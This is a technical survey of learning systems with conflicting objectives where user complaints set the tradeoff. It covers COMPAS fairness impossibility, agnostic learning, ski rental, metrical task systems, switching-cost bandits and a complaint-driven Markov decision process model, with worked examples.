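# Optimising systems with conflicting objectives when user feedback sets the tradeoff: models and guarantees

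## The problem and the basic concepts

Most large systems that learn from data serve several objectives at once. A service that recommends recipes or videos should show people things they want, offer some variety, earn money for its owner, keep the makers of its content in business, and work about as well for one group of users as for another. Each of these objectives is called a criterion, and a system can rarely satisfy all its criteria together. Designers usually decide before launch how much each criterion counts. A line of research that began in 2020 instead uses complaints and other reactions from users, which arrive only after launch, to choose which criteria the system serves.

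*A Theory of Learning with Competing Objectives and User Feedback*, by Awasthi, Cortes and colleagues, uses a recommender system as its main example. They think such a system can easily have hundreds of metrics. Users give feedback explicitly ("too spicy", "age inappropriate") or silently, by abandoning the page or no longer clicking. Specialists trace the complaints to criteria and engineers fix a few of those, after which different complaints come in.

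Interviews with engineers support this. Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, interviewed 35 practitioners and surveyed 267. Of the respondents, 51% said it was at least "very" accurate that their teams often found serious problems only after deployment. One engineer said that "you'll know if there's fairness issues if someone raises hell online". Yan, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-in-the-Workflow*, interviewed builders of recommenders at seven large technology companies. These builders often needed user feedback to find kinds of unfairness they had not anticipated, and in a typical project they wrote more than five new fairness metrics. One of them had thousands of user groups to consider.

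User feedback sometimes changes the tradeoff in public. In July 2022 Meta, which owns Instagram, wanted recommended posts to grow from 15% to 30% of users' feeds by the end of 2023 (Fortune, 2022). Users protested, and the head of Instagram conceded that the company's own data showed they were unhappy. A spokesperson then told Gizmodo that Meta was temporarily cutting recommendations, citing its findings and "community feedback". By 2026, users of Threads, another Meta service, could adjust their feeds more directly. *Threads Turns 'Dear Algo' Meme Into Official Feature* (Small, 2026) describes how a post that begins with "dear algo" and a request adjusts the writer's feed for three days.

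### Tension and incompatibility

Many objectives conflict only partly. LinkedIn, for instance, tried to balance relevance against freshness in a test that put posts up to three weeks old in some feeds, then withdrew the change, according to The Desk's *LinkedIn rolls back algorithm change that showed old posts in feeds* (2025). The strength of the conflict depends on the product. *Equity by Design?* (Seputis, Timans and Verma, 2026) studies two-sided markets, such as those between listeners and musicians. Earlier work had found that guaranteeing every producer a minimum of exposure could leave consumers no worse off. That is plausible with 1,000 listeners, 10 artists and one song per listener, because there are enough slots to give each artist 100 willing listeners. With ten recommendations per consumer, the full guarantee cut the relevance of what consumers saw by 15 to 25%. But a moderate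 guarantee sometimes improved simulated business results, because it moved exposure away from producers who already had more than enough. In all these cases, a designer can choose how much of one objective to give up for another.

Incompatibility is a stronger condition, in which no system can meet all the criteria at once, however much its designers spend. The standard example is COMPAS, a tool sold by Northpointe that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores from Broward County, Florida, and checked which defendants were arrested again within two years. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the counts in the first four rows below, with every score above "low" counted as higher risk. The percentages are calculated from those counts.

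| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Not rearrested, rated low | 990 | 1,139 |
| Not rearrested, rated higher | 805 | 349 |
| Rearrested, rated low | 532 | 461 |
| Rearrested, rated higher | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate (805 of 1,795; 349 of 1,488) | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate (532 of 1,901; 461 of 966) | 28% | 48% |
| Rearrested among those rated higher | 63% | 59% |
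| Rearrested in the whole group (base rate) | 51% | 39% |

ProPublica charged that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labelled higher risk. Northpointe answered with other measures, including the AUC, the chance that the tool ranks a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender. The two groups had almost equal results on measures of this kind. Other analysts pointed out that the scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponded to about the same chance of rearrest in both groups. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found an error in how ProPublica built its dataset. The error raises the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1%, but barely changes the false positive and false negative rates behind the charge.

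Both sides could be right about their own measure. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) explains why, using three conditions on a score that represents a probability. The first is calibration within each group, which means that in each group, 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 should reoffend. The second is that people who do not reoffend should receive the same average score in both groups, and the third is the same requirement for people who do. The paper proves that a score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the two groups have the same base rate of reoffending.

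The proof is short enough to run on the Broward counts. Calibration makes the scores at each level add up to the number of reoffenders at that level, so the scores of a whole group add up to its number of reoffenders. Call the size of the group N, the number of reoffenders μ, the average score of non-reoffenders x and that of reoffenders y. Then

(N − μ)x + μy = μ, or x = (1 − y) · μ/(N − μ).

For black defendants μ/(N − μ) is 1,901/1,795, or about 1.06. For white defendants it is 966/1,488, or about 0.65. The second and third conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups, so 1.06(1 − y) must equal 0.65(1 − y). This happens only when y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are the same and there is no contradiction. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only where prediction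 is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

Calibration and equal opportunity (the same true positive rate in each group) can hold together, although *Beyond Individual and Group Fairness* (Awasthi, Cortes and colleagues, 2020), which introduced a complaint-driven model, cites this theorem as showing that they cannot. Suppose half of group 1 reoffends and everyone in it gets the score 0.5. In group 2, a quarter reoffends. Half of its members, including all the reoffenders, get 0.5, and the other half get 0. The scores are calibrated in both groups and every reoffender gets 0.5, even though the base rates differ and prediction is far from perfect. The theorem's remaining condition fails, since non-reoffenders average 0.5 in group 1 and about 0.17 in group 2. The theorem does not cover AUC, so it explains the clash between error rates and calibration but leaves open whether equal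 error rates and equal AUC can hold together.

### States, choices and losses

A graph can represent conflicts between pairs of criteria, with one vertex per criterion and an edge between any two that cannot both be satisfied. An independent set is a set of vertices with no edge between any two of them. Suppose that in a recipe service, relevance conflicts with both diversity and advertising revenue, but diversity and revenue are compatible. Of the eight subsets of these three criteria, five are independent: the empty set, each criterion alone, and diversity with revenue. These are the combinations that the service can satisfy.

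A loss is a number that measures how badly things went in one time step. If today's complaints about diversity count for 0.3 and those about relevance for 0.1, today's loss is 0.4, and ten such days give a total loss of 4. Turning complaints into numbers takes judgement. *Can User Feedback Help Issue Detection?* (2025) studied a service with billions of users and found that a large proportion of feedback reported no issue and that the number of messages was not enough to identify every severe issue.

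The simplest model of learning from losses is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. In each round a player pulls one of several arms and sees only that arm's loss. Let the arms be two settings of the recipe service, A with an average daily loss of 0.4 and B with 0.3. The designers try each for a day and happen to see 0.2 for A and 0.5 for B. If they rely on those two days, they will keep A for good, adding 0.1 to the average daily loss, and they will never discover the mistake because they will collect no more data on B. A sensible method therefore keeps trying arms that look worse some of the time. In a related model, the experts problem, the player sees the losses of all the options after each round, which makes learning easier.

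A Markov decision process extends a bandit by letting earlier actions affect later losses. It has states, actions available in each state, and transitions, which give the next state (or the probabilities of the possible next states) for each state and action. A policy assigns an action to every state. Suppose the recipe service currently satisfies relevance, at a loss of 5 a day. The action "fix diversity" adds a one-time loss of 10 and moves the service to a state in which it satisfies diversity but not relevance, at a loss of 3 a day. Over 30 days, a policy of doing nothing gives a total loss of 150, while a policy of fixing diversity on the first day and then doing nothing gives 10 + 90 = 100. Over three days, doing nothing gives the lower loss, 15 against 19.

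Losses can be modelled as stochastic or adversarial. Stochastic losses are random draws from probability distributions that stay the same. If a complaint with loss 1 arrives each day with probability 0.3, independently of other days, 1,000 days bring about 300 complaints, seldom more than 30 above or below that, and past averages are a good guide to the future. Adversarial losses can follow any sequence, including a month without complaints followed by daily complaints about whichever criterion the designers have just given up. Daniely and Mansour (2019), in *Competitive ratio versus regret minimization*, describe drawbacks of both assumptions. Stochastic analysis is sensitive to the details of the assumed process. Worst-case analysis, which allows adversarial losses, avoids this sensitivity, but critics often call it too pessimistic, and for many problems no algorithm does well by its standard.

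### Regret and competitive ratio

Regret is the algorithm's total loss minus that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. If a system loses 46 over 100 days and the best single setting would have lost 40, the regret is 6, or 0.06 a day. Regret vanishes if its average per step tends to zero as the number of steps T grows. A regret equal to the square root of T comes to 1,000 after a million steps, an average of 0.001. A regret of T to the power 2/3 comes to 10,000, and its average also tends to zero, but more slowly. A regret of 0.1 · T does not vanish, because its average stays at 0.1. In a Markov decision process, the comparison is with the best policy, which may begin by moving to a better state.

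The competitive ratio divides the algorithm's loss by a benchmark's loss, instead of subtracting as regret does. Its benchmark is also more demanding, because it is the best sequence of choices that someone who knew all the losses in advance could make, and those choices can change over time. If an algorithm loses 12 on one input where this optimum loses 4, and 30 on another where the optimum loses 20, the ratios are 3 and 1.5. The competitive ratio is the largest such value over all possible inputs, so here it is at least 3. Many definitions also allow the algorithm a constant extra loss, which keeps the ratio from becoming very large when the optimum loses almost nothing.

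The two measures can give opposite assessments of the same behaviour. The rows below show examples over 1,000 days with two settings, A and B, and a cost of 5 for each change between them. In the first two rows, A costs nothing for the first 500 days and 1 a day afterwards, while B costs 1 a day for the first 500 days and nothing afterwards. In the last row, A always costs 1 a day and B always costs 2.

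| What the system does | Its loss | Best fixed choice | Best changing sequence | Regret | Ratio on this input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps A throughout | 500 | 500 | 5 | 0 | 100 |
| Changes from A to B one day late | 6 | 500 | 5 | −494 | 1.2 |
| Keeps B though A is always better | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2 |

A system that ignores the change on day 501 has no regret, because no fixed setting would have done better, but its loss is a hundred times what was necessary. In the last row, the ratio stays at 2 however long the system runs, while the regret grows by 1 every day. A guarantee of low regret is therefore most useful when one compromise stays good for a long time. A guaranteed ratio protects against shifting complaints, but it can allow a constant share of avoidable loss indefinitely. *A Tale of Two Metrics* (Andrew, Barman and colleagues, 2015) proves that in one broad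 class of problems, no algorithm can combine vanishing regret with a constant competitive ratio.

With either measure, the simplest way to find a good compromise is to try every combination of criteria and observe the complaints. Twenty criteria without any conflicts have 1,048,576 combinations. If the twenty form ten separate conflicting pairs, each pair has three possible conditions (the first criterion holds, the second holds, or neither does), which gives 59,049 combinations. Trying each one for a day would take about 160 years. Can a system find a good compromise from feedback without trying them all?

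## Before 2020: tradeoffs set in advance and decisions that are costly to change

Before 2020, researchers had two sets of tools for this problem. One is for choosing a compromise before launch, so that no search is needed afterwards. The other is for handling changes that require money or effort, including deciding when they are worthwhile.

### Choosing a tradeoff before launch

The most common method is a weighted sum. Let L_k(h) be the loss of a system h on objective k, and let there be p objectives. The designers choose weights λ_1, …, λ_p that are at least zero and add up to 1, and then look for the system with the smallest value of

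λ_1·L_1(h) + … + λ_p·L_p(h).

Pareto optimality can be defined without weighting the objectives. A system h is Pareto-optimal if no other system h′ has L_k(h′) ≤ L_k(h) for every objective k and a strictly smaller loss on at least one. Many systems usually meet this condition, so somebody still has to choose among them.

Agnostic learning assumes that the right weights are unknown and prepares for the worst ones. It looks for the system that achieves

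min over h of [ max over λ in Λ of λ_1·L_1(h) + … + λ_p·L_p(h) ],

where Λ is the set of weightings that the designers want protection against. If Λ contains every weighting, the worst one puts all the weight on the objective with the highest loss, so the method minimises the largest single loss.

Suppose the recipe service could launch in one of four versions:

| Version | Relevance loss | Diversity loss | Sum with equal weights | Larger of the two losses |
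|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 6 | 3.5 | 6 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 7 | 1 | 4 | 7 |

Equal weights select A. Pareto optimality excludes only C, which is worse than B on both objectives. Agnostic learning with every weighting in Λ selects B. No weights select B, so designers who only adjust weights will never find it. With weight w on relevance, the sums are 6 − 5w for A, 4 for B and 1 + 6w for D, so B does at least as well as A only if w is at most 0.4, and at least as well as D only if w is at least 0.5.

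This gap closes if the service can mix versions. Using A on six days out of eleven and D on the other five gives an average loss of about 3.7 on both objectives, which is better than B. The mixture also minimises the weighted sum that puts weight 5/11 on relevance. The same holds more generally when the losses and the set of available systems are convex, which roughly means that designers can blend any two systems and the blend does no worse than their average. Agnostic learning then amounts to minimising a weighted sum whose weights come from the losses rather than the designers' preferences.

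Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, developed the method for models that learn from data spread over many devices. Standard training weights each source by how much data it has. In their example, most of the training data comes from expensive phones. On those phones 70% of users are technical, compared with only 5% on most other phones. A model that fits the training data well would suit the majority of users badly.

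More data does not solve this problem, as they show with an example of two sources. All examples from source 1 belong to class 1, while those from source 2 belong to class 0 or class 1 with equal probability. A model assigns a probability to each class, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the correct class. With equal weights on the sources, the best model assigns class 1 a probability of 3/4, for a loss of 0.29 on source 1 and 0.84 on source 2. The agnostic model assigns class 1 a probability of 1/2, for a loss of 0.69 on both. The worst loss falls by log(2/√3), or about 0.14, even with unlimited data. But the average loss rises from 0.56 to 0.69, which is almost as much as the worst loss falls.

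In *Agnostic Learning with Multiple Objectives*, Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2020) apply agnostic learning to objectives instead of data sources. They argue that fixed weights can produce a good total while significantly harming individual objectives, and that designers often do not know their true preferences or cannot express them as weights. However, one objective that is hard to improve can dominate the choice in agnostic learning. Designers can limit this by making Λ smaller, but they are then setting a tradeoff again. If Λ allows only weights between 0.45 and 0.55 on relevance, the worst sums are 3.75 for A, 4 for B and 4.3 for D, and the method selects A again.

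Guarding against many objectives may also take more data. *Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning* (2022) restates the guarantee of Cortes and colleagues with an error term of order √(N/n) for N objectives and n examples. If the number of objectives doubles, the number of examples must also double to keep this term the same size. The 2022 paper's own bound treats each objective separately and does not depend on the size of the set of weightings.

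A tradeoff can also come from a person's example. In *Robust Multi-objective Learning with Mentor Feedback*, Agarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues (2014) consider a learner that sees the actions of an outside agent, the mentor, during training. Afterwards, it must improve on the mentor's actions as much as possible across all objectives, without seeing them. If an editor's choice of recipes scores 6 for relevance and 3 for diversity, a choice that scores 7 and 4 is an improvement, but one that scores 9 and 2 is not, because it is less diverse. Their algorithm has vanishing regret compared with the best possible improvement, and they prove that no algorithm can have a better bound. The bound does not depend on the number of actions and grows only with the logarithm of the number of objectives, so going from 10 objectives to 100 at most doubles it. As with methods that ask users to compare options,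 designers don't have to state weights, but the mentor provides feedback only during training.

A good reason to set the tradeoff in advance is that others can then check and enforce it. A court or company can announce that its system will have equal false positive rates, an auditor can test this against the records, and a regulator can punish a breach. ProPublica could examine COMPAS with little more than scores and arrest records because error rates have a fixed definition. Awasthi and colleagues, who argue for the opposite approach, concede that a static definition of fairness may be more convenient for regulators. A tradeoff that changes in response to complaints is harder to enforce. Two defendants with identical records could receive different scores because other people complained between their hearings, and people who do not know that a system scored them will not complain.

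Awasthi and colleagues reply that a system built around one metric works at first but becomes unrealistic over time. Once people use it, hidden biases emerge, and designers receive complaints from groups and about metrics they had not considered. This fits the experience of the practitioners Holstein and colleagues surveyed. Agnostic learning does not help with such problems, because every weighting in Λ gives zero weight to an objective that nobody listed.

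The reply is convincing against fixed weights but less so against public commitments in general, since a company could publish the rule by which complaints change the tradeoff and let auditors check it. The reply also applies in part to Awasthi and colleagues' model, which starts from a given list of criteria too. Complaints change which criteria the system serves, but people still have to notice a new kind of problem and add it to the list.

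### Ski rental and metrical task systems

Revising a tradeoff after launch requires engineers' time, new data or a loss of accuracy. A team that reacts to every complaint will waste money on problems that would have passed on their own, but waiting too long lets avoidable complaints continue.

The simplest version of this dilemma is the ski-rental problem. A skier can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for 10, and does not know how many days lie ahead. A team that can either bear complaints worth 1 a day or spend 10 once to end them faces the same choice. A skier who knew the number of days, d, would pay the smaller of d and 10. A good rule for a skier who does not know d is to rent for nine days and buy on the tenth. If the skiing stops within nine days, the skier has paid no more than necessary. Otherwise the skier pays 9 + 10 = 19 when 10 would have been enough, a ratio of 1.9. For a purchase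 price of s, the ratio is (2s − 1)/s, or 2 − 1/s, which is always below 2, so the rule is 2-competitive.

No other fixed day of purchase does better. For a skier who plans to buy on day i, the worst outcome is that the skiing ends on that same day. The skier has then paid (i − 1) + s, and the optimum is the smaller of i and s:

| Planned day of purchase | Cost if skiing ends that day | Optimum | Ratio |
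|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 6 | 15 | 6 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 19 | 10 | 1.9 |
| 15 | 24 | 10 | 2.4 |

Choosing the purchase day at random lowers the expected ratio, provided that whoever sets the length of the season cannot see the outcome of the random choice. MIT's *Competitive Analysis* (2006), the course notes that contain the derivation above, calculates that buying on day 5 with probability 0.39 and on day 10 otherwise lowers the ratio to about 1.70. The ratio for the best randomised rule approaches e/(e − 1), or about 1.58. The notes cite an early application in *Competitive snoopy caching* (Karlin, Manasse and colleagues, 1988), which studies computers in which several processors each keep copies of data, and a copy is worth keeping only if it saves communication. For any sequence of operations, the paper's algorithms communicate at most a constant factor more than the minimum.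 The 2020 algorithm for complaints in arbitrary order builds on the same idea.

Buying skis is final, whereas a service with conflicting criteria may have to change back, because fixing relevance unfixes diversity. Borodin, Linial and Saks (1992), in *An Optimal On-Line Algorithm for Metrical Task System*, provide a model for repeated changes. A metrical task system has n states and a cost d(i, j) for moving from state i to state j. This cost is the same in both directions, and a detour through a third state never makes a move cheaper. At each step a task arrives, which is a list of n costs, one for each state. The algorithm reads the list, chooses a state, and pays for the move and for the task. If it is in state s_t at step t and T_t is the list for that step, its total cost is the sum over all steps of

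d(s_{t−1}, s_t) + T_t(s_t).

With two states, a version of the ski-rental rule works well. If a move costs 10, the algorithm stays in state A until its tasks there have cost 10, then moves to B and does the same before moving back. (For simplicity, suppose that the costs reach 10 exactly.) Each round costs 40. During that round, any other schedule either moves at least once, at a cost of 10, or stays in one state and incurs at least the 10 that tasks in that state cost while the algorithm was there. The algorithm's total cost is therefore at most four times the optimum, plus a constant for an unfinished round.

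Borodin and colleagues prove that the best competitive ratio of any deterministic algorithm is exactly 2n − 1, whatever the moving costs are. For two states this gives 3, a little better than the rule above. To show that no deterministic algorithm can do better, they use an adversary that charges a tiny amount ε in the algorithm's current state and nothing elsewhere. Their calculation is equivalent to comparing the algorithm with 2n − 1 rivals, one in the algorithm's state and two in each of the others. Each charge falls on one rival, which incurs the same cost as the algorithm. When the algorithm moves from i to j, one rival moves from j to i at the same cost, which restores this arrangement. The rivals' total cost equals the algorithm's, apart from the cost of taking their first positions and an error that disappears as ε shrinks. At least one rival therefore incurs no more than 1/(2n −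 1) of the algorithm's cost. Since a deterministic algorithm is predictable, someone who knew the sequence of charges in advance could follow that rival's path.

Moving costs may differ by direction when one criterion is more expensive to fix than another. If they do, the guarantee of Borodin and colleagues weakens to at most (n − 1)(2n − 1).

### Bandits with switching costs

In a metrical task system, the algorithm learns the cost of each task in every state, whereas a deployed service receives only the complaints caused by its current state. Bandit problems model this limited feedback, and in the version with switching costs, each change of arm also adds 1 to the player's loss.

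Switching costs hardly matter when losses are stochastic. Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir (2013), in *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries*, show that a player can keep regret to the order of √(T · log log log T) with only about log log T switches. For a million rounds, log log T is about 2.6 and log log log T is about 1, so the bound is practically a multiple of √T. So few switches are enough because, with stochastic losses, it does not matter when the player observes each arm. Playing A for ten thousand rounds and then B for ten thousand takes one switch and allows as good a comparison as constant alternation.

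An adversary can take this advantage away by making each loss depend on earlier ones. In the construction by Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, the loss of A is a random walk, so each value is the previous one plus a random step of typical size 1. The loss of B is the same walk shifted up or down by T^(−1/3), which is 0.01 for a million rounds. A player who stays with one arm sees a random walk and learns nothing about which arm is better. The player can learn this only by switching, because the change in loss then includes the gap between the arms as well as the random step.

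To detect a gap of 0.01 among steps of size 1, the player needs on the order of (1/0.01)² = 10,000 switches, which add 10,000 to the regret. Without that many switches, the player can only guess, and a wrong guess adds 0.01 in each of a million rounds, which also totals 10,000. Either way, the regret is of order T^(2/3). The theorem's exact lower bound is T^(2/3)/40, which is 250 in this example.

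Most bandit models require losses between 0 and 1, but the random walk in this construction typically wanders about 1,000 away from its start over a million steps. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013) fixes this with a different walk. The value at time t adds a random step to the value at an earlier time, found by writing t in binary and changing its last 1 to 0. Time 180, for example, builds on time 176. Over a million rounds, no value then contains more than 20 random steps, so the walk stays within bounds when the steps are small. Each switch still reveals only a little, because few values after it build directly on values before it. The lower bound of T^(2/3) still holds, up to logarithmic factors.

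This adversary fixes all losses before the game begins, so it does not react to the player. A real service could face a similar problem without an adversary. If complaints of every kind rise and fall with the season or the news, a team that prioritises relevance in November and diversity in December cannot tell whether a change in complaints came from its decision or from outside events. A company that can test both settings on random halves of its users avoids this problem because it observes both at once. Dekel and colleagues note that when the player can see the losses of every option, known algorithms keep regret at the order of √T despite switching costs.

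A player who sees only one loss at a time can achieve T^(2/3) by dividing the rounds into blocks and using one arm throughout each block. With a million rounds in blocks of 100, there are at most 10,000 switches, and a standard bandit algorithm applied to the 10,000 blocks has a regret of the order of 100 · √10,000, which is also 10,000. For years nobody knew whether this simple method was the best possible. Gan (2026), in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, proves that it is not. For K arms, up to a constant factor, the smallest achievable regret including switching costs is

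K^(1/3) · T^(2/3) / log^(2/3)(2 + T/K),

or T if that is smaller. Gan's algorithm switches a few times at random moments within each block and gives more weight to losses observed close to a switch, which are the most informative ones in the constructions above. For two arms and a million rounds, the logarithmic term is about 5.6. This is a real saving, but the regret still grows much faster than √T.

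### The number of states

All these tools are hard to apply directly to competing criteria because k criteria can produce up to 2^k states, and exponentially many often remain when the criteria conflict.

For twenty criteria without conflicts, the ratio 2n − 1 is 2,097,151, which is too large to be a useful guarantee. Randomisation greatly improves it. *Markov Metrical Task Systems* (Coester and Tudose, 2026), a study of tasks that arrive at random, reports that the best ratio for randomised algorithms is between the order of log n and (log n)², depending on the moving costs. With 2^k states, that is between the order of k and k². But such an algorithm still needs to know the cost of each task in every state, which a service cannot observe.

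Bandit algorithms work without this knowledge, but they need time to try the arms. In Gan's formula, the regret remains proportional to T until the number of rounds exceeds the number of arms. With 1,048,576 states and one decision a day, that takes almost 2,900 years. Standard algorithms for Markov decision processes have a similar problem. Awasthi and colleagues point out that the running time and regret bounds of these algorithms depend on the number of states multiplied by the number of actions. Here there are 21 actions, one for fixing each of the 20 criteria and one for doing nothing, so the product is about 22 million.

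These guarantees are weak because they allow the loss in each state to be unrelated to the losses in all others. Guarantees can be much stronger when the losses have special structure. In the k-server problem, which Coester and Tudose mention, k servers move between n points to answer requests. With five servers and 50 points, there are 2,118,760 possible arrangements and the general bound is a ratio of over four million, but a deterministic algorithm achieves a ratio of five. Complaints may also have useful structure. If complaints about relevance depend on only three or four of the twenty criteria, a week of observations in one state also provides information about thousands of states that the service has never tried.

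## The 2020 model: complaints, conflicting criteria and the cost of a fix

In August 2020, Awasthi and colleagues published a model of both the conflicts between criteria and the structure of the complaints about them. They wrote the model for complaints about fairness, but the mathematics works for any kind of objective. The designers know in advance which criteria conflict and what it costs to fix each one, but they can learn how many complaints each combination of criteria will bring only by running the system.

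### Criteria, conflicts and fixes

The vertices of the conflict graph are the k criteria, v_1, …, v_k, and its edges join criteria that conflict. Each criterion is either fixed (satisfied by the system) or unfixed, and all are unfixed at launch. In each time step, the system can fix one criterion v_i, which costs c_i and unfixes every criterion that shares an edge with v_i. It can also take the null action, which costs nothing and changes nothing, while the designers wait for more data. The complaints for that step then arrive and add to the loss of the criteria they concern.

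The fixing cost covers whatever a repair requires. Equalising false positive rates may take only an extra term in the function that training minimises, but requiring the system to treat similar people similarly may take new data and a learned measure of similarity. Complaint losses can include bad publicity or legal consequences. Designers can estimate fixing costs from past repairs and find the edges by checking how earlier fixes to one criterion affected the others.

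The model adds all these quantities together, so they need a common unit. Somebody has to decide how many complaints a week of engineering is worth, and whether a complaint about age-inappropriate content counts for more than one about spicy food. Awasthi and colleagues' 2024 version assumes predetermined costs for complaints. Designers therefore still set a kind of weight in advance, but it applies to each complaint about a criterion rather than to the criterion itself, so a criterion that nobody complains about has no influence, whatever its weight.

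Some conflicts involve three criteria. Suppose any two of v_1, v_2 and v_3 can hold together, but not all three. Edges between the three vertices cannot represent this, because each edge would forbid a possible pair. Awasthi and colleagues add a vertex for the joint criterion "v_1 and v_2" and connect it to v_3.

This construction needs another rule, which the paper does not give. Under its definitions, the joint vertex is a fourth criterion that can stay unfixed while v_1 and v_2 are both fixed. The graph then allows 12 states, including one in which v_1, v_2 and v_3 are all fixed. If the joint vertex must be fixed exactly when v_1 and v_2 both are, seven states remain, covering every combination of the three original criteria except the impossible one. Designers must also choose whether the system gives up v_1 or v_2 if it fixes v_3 while both are fixed, because the graph does not determine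 this. In the experiments of the 2024 version, the system gives up the criterion with the highest loss, apart from the one it has just fixed, and repeats this until the combination is possible.

### The Markov decision process

In the stochastic version of the model, a state s is a list of k bits, with s(i) = 1 if criterion i is fixed and 0 otherwise. A state is valid if its fixed criteria form an independent set of the conflict graph. There are k + 1 actions. Action i fixes criterion i, and action 0 is the null action. From state s, action i leads to the state s′ with s′(i) = 1, s′(j) = 0 for every neighbour j of i, and all other bits unchanged.

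In state s, the complaints about criterion i produce a random loss between 0 and some bound B, with mean μ_i^s. A fixed criterion can still draw complaints, and the losses of different criteria may depend on one another. If action a leads to state s′, the expected loss of the step is

c_a + μ_1^{s′} + … + μ_k^{s′},

where c_0 = 0. The complaints are those of the new state, so a fix takes effect in the same step.

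The transitions are deterministic, and only the complaints are random. This is a strong assumption, since a real attempt to equalise error rates may fail or may unexpectedly break something. (*Beyond Binary* (Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) describes this model's transitions as probabilistic, but both the 2020 and the 2024 definitions make them deterministic.)

Awasthi and colleagues discuss a case that the assumption excludes, which Joseph and colleagues (2016) had studied. A program repeatedly chooses between options of unknown average quality, and may favour one option over another only if its average quality is higher. The conflict graph for this problem has one vertex for each pair of options, or 45 for ten options, and no edges. But whether a choice is fair to a given pair depends on the unknown averages, so the program cannot predict which state its action will lead to. Joseph and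 colleagues solved this by using the special structure of their criterion. A model that allows arbitrary criteria needs an assumption about the transitions instead.

The list of actions also has a gap. Read literally, it lets a system unfix a criterion only by fixing one of its neighbours, so the system could never return to having nothing fixed, and a criterion without conflicts would stay fixed forever. In the 2024 version unfixing is free, which suggests that a system may unfix a criterion at any time. The learning algorithms need this because they have to move between arbitrary states.

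Since the transitions are known, the designers only need to learn how good each state is. Let

g(s) = μ_1^s + … + μ_k^s

be the expected complaint loss per step of staying in state s, and let s* be the valid state with the smallest g. The best long-run policy is to move to s* and stay there. The regret over T steps is

E[λ(s_1, a_1) + … + λ(s_T, a_T)] − E[λ(s*_1, a*_1) + … + λ(s*_T, a*_T)],

where λ is the loss of a step, including any fixing cost, s_t and a_t are the algorithm's state and action at step t, and the starred ones are those of the best policy. Both start with nothing fixed.

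The definition of s* does not include the cost of reaching it. From launch, a system can reach s* with at most k fixes. If no fix costs more than c, these fixes cost at most kc, and the complaints received before reaching s* add at most k²B. With 20 criteria, c = 10 and B = 1, the total is at most 600. This total does not grow with T, and over a million steps it adds at most 0.0006 to the average loss.

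### An example with three criteria

In the recipe service, relevance conflicts with both diversity and advertising revenue, so the conflict graph is a path v_1–v_2–v_3, where v_1 is diversity, v_2 is relevance and v_3 is revenue. Suppose the average daily complaint loss from an unfixed criterion is 3 for diversity, 4 for relevance and 3 for revenue, and the loss from any fixed criterion is 1. Each fix costs 2.

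| Fixed criteria | Diversity loss | Relevance loss | Revenue loss | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| Relevance | 3 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Diversity | 1 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| Revenue | 3 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| Diversity and revenue | 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 |

The best state, s*, is in the last row. But at launch relevance draws the most complaints, and fixing it also gives the lowest loss on the first day, 2 + 7 = 9, compared with 10 for any other action. The service then loses 7 a day, and any further change raises the loss at first. Fixing diversity undoes the relevance fix, so the loss on the first day is 2 + 8 = 10. Fixing revenue on the second day brings the loss down to 2 + 6 = 8, and from the third day it is 6. Over d days (d ≥ 2), the total loss is 6d + 6 for moving to s* and 7d for staying, so moving gives the lower total from the seventh day. A team that judges each change by the next day's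 complaints will never move to s*, and its regret will grow by 1 a day.

A team that each day fixes the criterion with the most complaints does even worse. Once relevance is fixed, diversity and revenue are tied at 3, so the team fixes one of them. This unfixes relevance, which again has the highest loss, so the team fixes it again. The daily loss alternates between 9 and 10 and averages 9.5, compared with 10 if the team did nothing. Fixing relevance saves 3 and fixing either of the others saves 2, but a ranking by complaints doesn't show that fixing relevance prevents two fixes that together save 4.

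The cost of reaching s* can matter over short periods. In the example, going straight to s* from launch costs 6T + 6 over T days, while fixing relevance and staying there costs 7T + 2, so the two are equal after four days. If each fix cost 100 instead of 2, they would be equal only after 102 days. A service whose complaints change every few months might then do better by fixing relevance alone, although that state's g is higher.

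### Correlation sets

With only five states, a team could try them all. With twenty criteria and no conflicts there are over a million states, and if their losses were unrelated, each would have twenty unknown means. The model avoids this with correlation sets, which are small groups of criteria whose joint configuration determines part of the complaint loss of each member. There are n such sets, C_1, …, C_n, with at most m members each, and the designers know which criteria belong to which set. In state s, the set C_j adds an amount θ_j^s to the mean loss of each of its members. This amount depends only on which members of C_j are fixed, so

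μ_i^s = the sum of θ_j^s over all sets C_j that contain i.

A criterion unrelated to any other forms a set of its own.

A set with m members has at most 2^m configurations, so the model has at most n · 2^m unknown numbers. In the table above, each criterion is a set of its own, and six numbers determine all five rows. A service with 20 criteria, modelled as 20 single sets and 30 pairs, has at most 20 · 2 + 30 · 4 = 160 unknowns, instead of about 21 million. Designers who do not know which pairs matter can include all 190 and still have only 800 unknowns. If the two members of a pair conflict, they cannot both be fixed, which removes one of the pair's four numbers.

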